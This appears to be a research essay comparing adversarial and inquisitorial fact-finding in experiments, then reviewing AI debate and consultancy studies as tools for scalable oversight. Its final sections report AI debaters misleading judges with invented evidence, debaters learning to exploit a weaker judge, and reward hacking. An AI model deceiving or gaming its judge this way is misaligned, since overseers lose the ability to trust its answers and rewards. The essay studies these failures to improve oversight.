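The landlord in the deposit dispute lost because he could not find out about the tenant's camera. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) report in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* that Block and colleagues ran an experiment in 2000 to test how much such knowledge matters. Only the party who ought to lose had the information that would discredit it. In the adversarial version, the two parties developed and presented the facts, and a passive referee decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

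The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when the party in the right knew nothing about the damaging information, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when that party had a clue to its content. This suggests that an opponent can replace an investigator only if he has some idea what to look for.

Sometimes neither procedure brought out the decisive facts. In Shin's theory, an adversarial judge can still learn from this, because if the party who more often has proof shows none, that party is probably in the wrong. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that their subjects did not reason this way. Adversarial deciders tended more than inquisitorial ones to divide the stake equally. In a 2004 paper on the same question, which Guerra and colleagues also describe, inquisitorial deciders were more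 accurate than adversarial ones when the facts stayed hidden.

Dividing the stake when neither side has proof can make judgments much less accurate. In the earlier example, A has proof in 90% of the cases where it is right, and B has proof in 40% of the cases where it is right. A judge who finds for B whenever both are silent is wrong in 5% of all disputes. A judge who tosses a coin in those cases, which on average gives each side the same as an equal division, is wrong in 17.5%. The neutral investigator had the same 17.5% error rate, so the whole advantage of the adversarial procedure came from an inference from silence that these subjects did not make.

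Guerra and colleagues tested the contest models with 234 students in Lausanne. One student played a doctor who chose whether to take costly care, and another played a patient, who was more likely to be harmed if the doctor was careless. If they went to court over 100 points, both chose how much to spend, and the bigger spender won. The doctor had the stronger case if he had taken care, and otherwise the patient did. The party with the stronger case had a head start of 20 points in the adversarial game and 70 in the inquisitorial game, where the judge's own findings count for more.

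In equilibrium, the stronger case should win 52% of the time with the small head start and 74.5% with the large one. When the students could not settle out of court, they spent more than the theory predicts. They spent an average of 53 points each in the adversarial game, where the prediction was 40, and 41 in the inquisitorial game, where it was 15. Even so, the stronger case won the adversarial game more often than predicted. One reason is that patients with a weak case spent less than those with a strong one, when they should have spent more to make up for the head start.

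Verdicts were more accurate in the inquisitorial game. But the experimenters built the judge's knowledge into the rules, so this is evidence about how litigants respond to a court that gives merit a lot of weight. It doesn't test whether investigating judges actually find out which side has the stronger case.

### Parties who are more honest than they need to be

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had competing experts make statements to subjects who acted as jurors. The experts told the truth often enough for the jurors to improve their decisions. This result is contrary to the game-theoretic prediction (the babbling argument) that a judge learns nothing from two opposed parties who both know the truth but can't prove any of it.

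The benefit has limits. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony by itself did not enable unsophisticated subjects to decide like sophisticated ones. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research on jurors, reports that opposing experts do point out flaws in each other's research when there are any, but jurors seem to respond by trusting expert evidence less in general. They don't seem to get better at telling good methods from bad, so the sound expert gains no advantage if jurors discount both equally.

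*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) studies claims that a judge can partly check. It uses Glazer and Rubinstein's models, in which the judge can verify one fact. A sender knows two numbers from 1 to 9, with every pair equally likely. The receiver, who acts as the judge, should accept if the numbers add up to at least 11, but the sender always wants the receiver to accept. The sender makes a claim about both numbers, and the receiver then sees one of them. In one version the receiver chooses which number to see, and in the other the sender chooses.

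In the best equilibrium for the receiver, she accepts exactly when at least one number is 7 or higher. This rule gives the right decision for 66 of the 81 pairs, or 81%, compared with 56% if she rejects everyone. She can follow it without promising anything in advance, but many other equilibria are worse, and the theory gives no obvious reason to expect the best one.

Senders usually exaggerated their lower number. Receivers replied sensibly but inconsistently, and did worse than the best equilibrium allows. Receivers' results did not differ significantly between the two versions, so they lost little by letting the sender choose what to show. Some senders admitted that they had a bad pair, although this could not help them. One of Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rules, in a form that also took the sender's claims into account, would have worked best against these senders. Receivers fell short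 because they did not follow it consistently.

### Accuracy, wins and gains

Experiments on AI debate use several measures of success, and the same debates can score well on one and poorly on another. The judge's accuracy is the share of questions she answers correctly. The honest side's win rate is the share of disputes in which the party defending the correct answer wins. The gain is the judge's accuracy minus the accuracy she would have had without help.

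If every question has one debater on each side, accuracy and win rate are the same number. They separate when the debaters choose their own answers, because two debaters who agree have nothing to dispute. Suppose two systems answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge accepts any answer they agree on. With invented numbers for an easy and a hard set of questions, the results could be:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
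|---|---|---|
| Both systems are right | 60 | 20 |
| Both systems are wrong | 10 | 30 |
| The systems disagree | 30 | 50 |
| Honest side wins | 21 | 40 |
| Honest side's win rate | 70% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy | 81% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy alone | 85% | 50% |
| Gain | −4 points | +10 points |

The debates made the judge less accurate on the easy questions, though she still did better on those than on the hard ones. On the hard questions, the debates helped and the honest side won four out of five disputes, but she still got 40 answers wrong. In 30 of these, both systems had made the same mistake and nobody objected.

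Many experiments instead compare debate with a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The experimenter usually assigns that answer, and it is wrong half the time. A judge might score 70% alone, 70% after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. Debate would then beat consultancy by ten percentage points without improving her accuracy over judging alone.

### One adviser or two

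Early experiments with debates in words mostly used questions about a long text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in those consultancies to advisers who obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models judge, and that the judges did even better when the debaters were more persuasive.

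Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. It did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues.

The difference arises partly because a judge who has not read the text lacks facts, which a debater can supply by quoting the right passage. The judge must be able to trust those quotations. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, where competitive debate did worse than a single model, debaters misled the judge with invented evidence. A judge who can see the whole problem instead needs an opposing debater to spot an error she has missed.

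In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 judges who already held strong opinions assess factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one randomly assigned side in 448 consultancies, with reference sources to cite in both formats.

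| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Consultancies where the adviser was right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancies where the adviser was wrong | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine figures that Rahman and colleagues give separately for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge. A single adviser moved the judges much further than a debate did, in whichever direction the adviser argued. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, they would be about as accurate as after a debate, and a more reliable adviser would make them more accurate than a debate would. The ten-point advantage over consultancy therefore depends on the adviser being wrong half the time, and debate is most valuable when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

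The experiment also tests an old argument for adversarial trials, that hearing both sides weakens prejudice. Thibaut and colleagues found support for it in 1972, when they compared facts presented by two people with facts presented by one. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Among sceptical judges, debate did better than consultancy by less than five points, a difference that could be due to chance.

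### People who start with a false belief

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues looked more closely at judges whose beliefs favor the wrong side. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement is that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the false one is that it only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

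Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns a side and up to 100 words a turn. The judges, whom the researchers recruited online, chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Other judges questioned a single adviser instead, who defended an assigned statement. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
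| Right before | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
| Right after | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |
| Wrong at first, then switched | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then switched | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant. The debate judges started below 50%, so they would have gained about nine points on average by choosing again at random. But chance does not explain all of the gain, because the last two rows show that after a debate, judges who were wrong switched more than three times as often as judges who were right. After a consultancy, the two groups switched about equally often, so switching had almost nothing to do with which answer was correct. Consultancy nevertheless raised the judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68.

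The final accuracy of 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With so few judges, the final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance, and the pattern of switching is stronger evidence.

These judges could check very little because the researchers told them not to look anything up, so the conditions were close to cheap talk, where debate need not help. They may still have been able to compare the claims with what they already knew. In the supersonic debate, for example, one side cited Concorde's commercial flights from 1976, and many readers will have heard of Concorde.

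The false side may also have been easier to beat than the theory assumes. Developers train these models to be truthful, and the researchers required each debater to keep to its assigned position because they feared the two would converge. Carro and colleagues had earlier found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued in line with their own beliefs. An experiment that assigns sides to such models does not show how people would fare against a system that has learned to lie well.

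A second group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58%, compared with 51% on the first question before reading it. The difference is too small to establish that the correction carries over to the new question.

Combining several judges helped more. Carro and colleagues placed people who had read the same debate into hypothetical groups of three and combined their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

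### The same debates before AI judges

Results varied much more when language models judged these debates. The table gives the models' accuracy when the researchers assigned them no beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
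| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models in the table, only the improvement of GPT-5.2 and the decline of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant, so the study's title is somewhat too sweeping about AI models. The title also refers to the gain in accuracy from the debate, not to accuracy itself. Every model here except Gemma-3-4B was far more accurate than people both before and after the debate.

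Carro and colleagues think the training data probably already covered most of the facts, which left the models little to learn. That would also explain why Khan and colleagues found clear gains for AI judges, whose training could not have supplied the answers to questions about a hidden text. Gemma-3-4B, which lost almost 25 points, seems instead to have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

Whether debate helped Claude Sonnet 4 depends on the comparison. Its accuracy after a debate was slightly higher than the 76.6% it reached after a consultancy with one adviser, but lower than its accuracy with no help.

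To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false view of each subject. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%), but not the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false view fell from 13% to 8%, whereas people with a false view rose from 20% to 44%. Models and people are hard to compare here, because a model that sticks to its assigned view may just be following its instructions.

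Adding more AI judges did not help much either. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% against 18% in panels of three). Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%. Copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, so adding more copies does not correct them. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the benefit may not come from mixing models alone.

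### Critics whose objections a judge can check

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not assign sides to the debaters. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone, again for its own answer, so no model had to defend an answer it would reject. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and the judge had access to both the problem and the solution.

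The score, called macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
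| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In all five pairings the critic solved more problems than the judge, so that advantage alone was not enough for success. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For instance, a critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors. Those judges also checked much less after hearing the critic and treated its objection as an opinion to summarise.

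These conditions correspond to the assumptions in AI debate theory that the opponent can find the flaw and that the judge can verify it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

When the conditions held, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions they rejected. This is useful for training, where approving a wrong solution rewards the model for its mistake.

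Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This result is compatible with the models in which long exchanges let a judge settle harder questions. In those models, each round narrows the dispute until a single step remains that the judge can check. In these tasks, a failing test input gave the judge something to check immediately, so further rounds could add little.

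### Debaters who train to win

Apart from Khan and colleagues' work on persuasiveness, the experiments with language models described so far provide little evidence about debaters that have adapted to their judge. A model without debate training may play a strategy far from equilibrium.

Carro and colleagues cite three studies that did train debaters. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking with debate training than with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Carro and colleagues call this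 result the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, but regard preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an unsolved problem.
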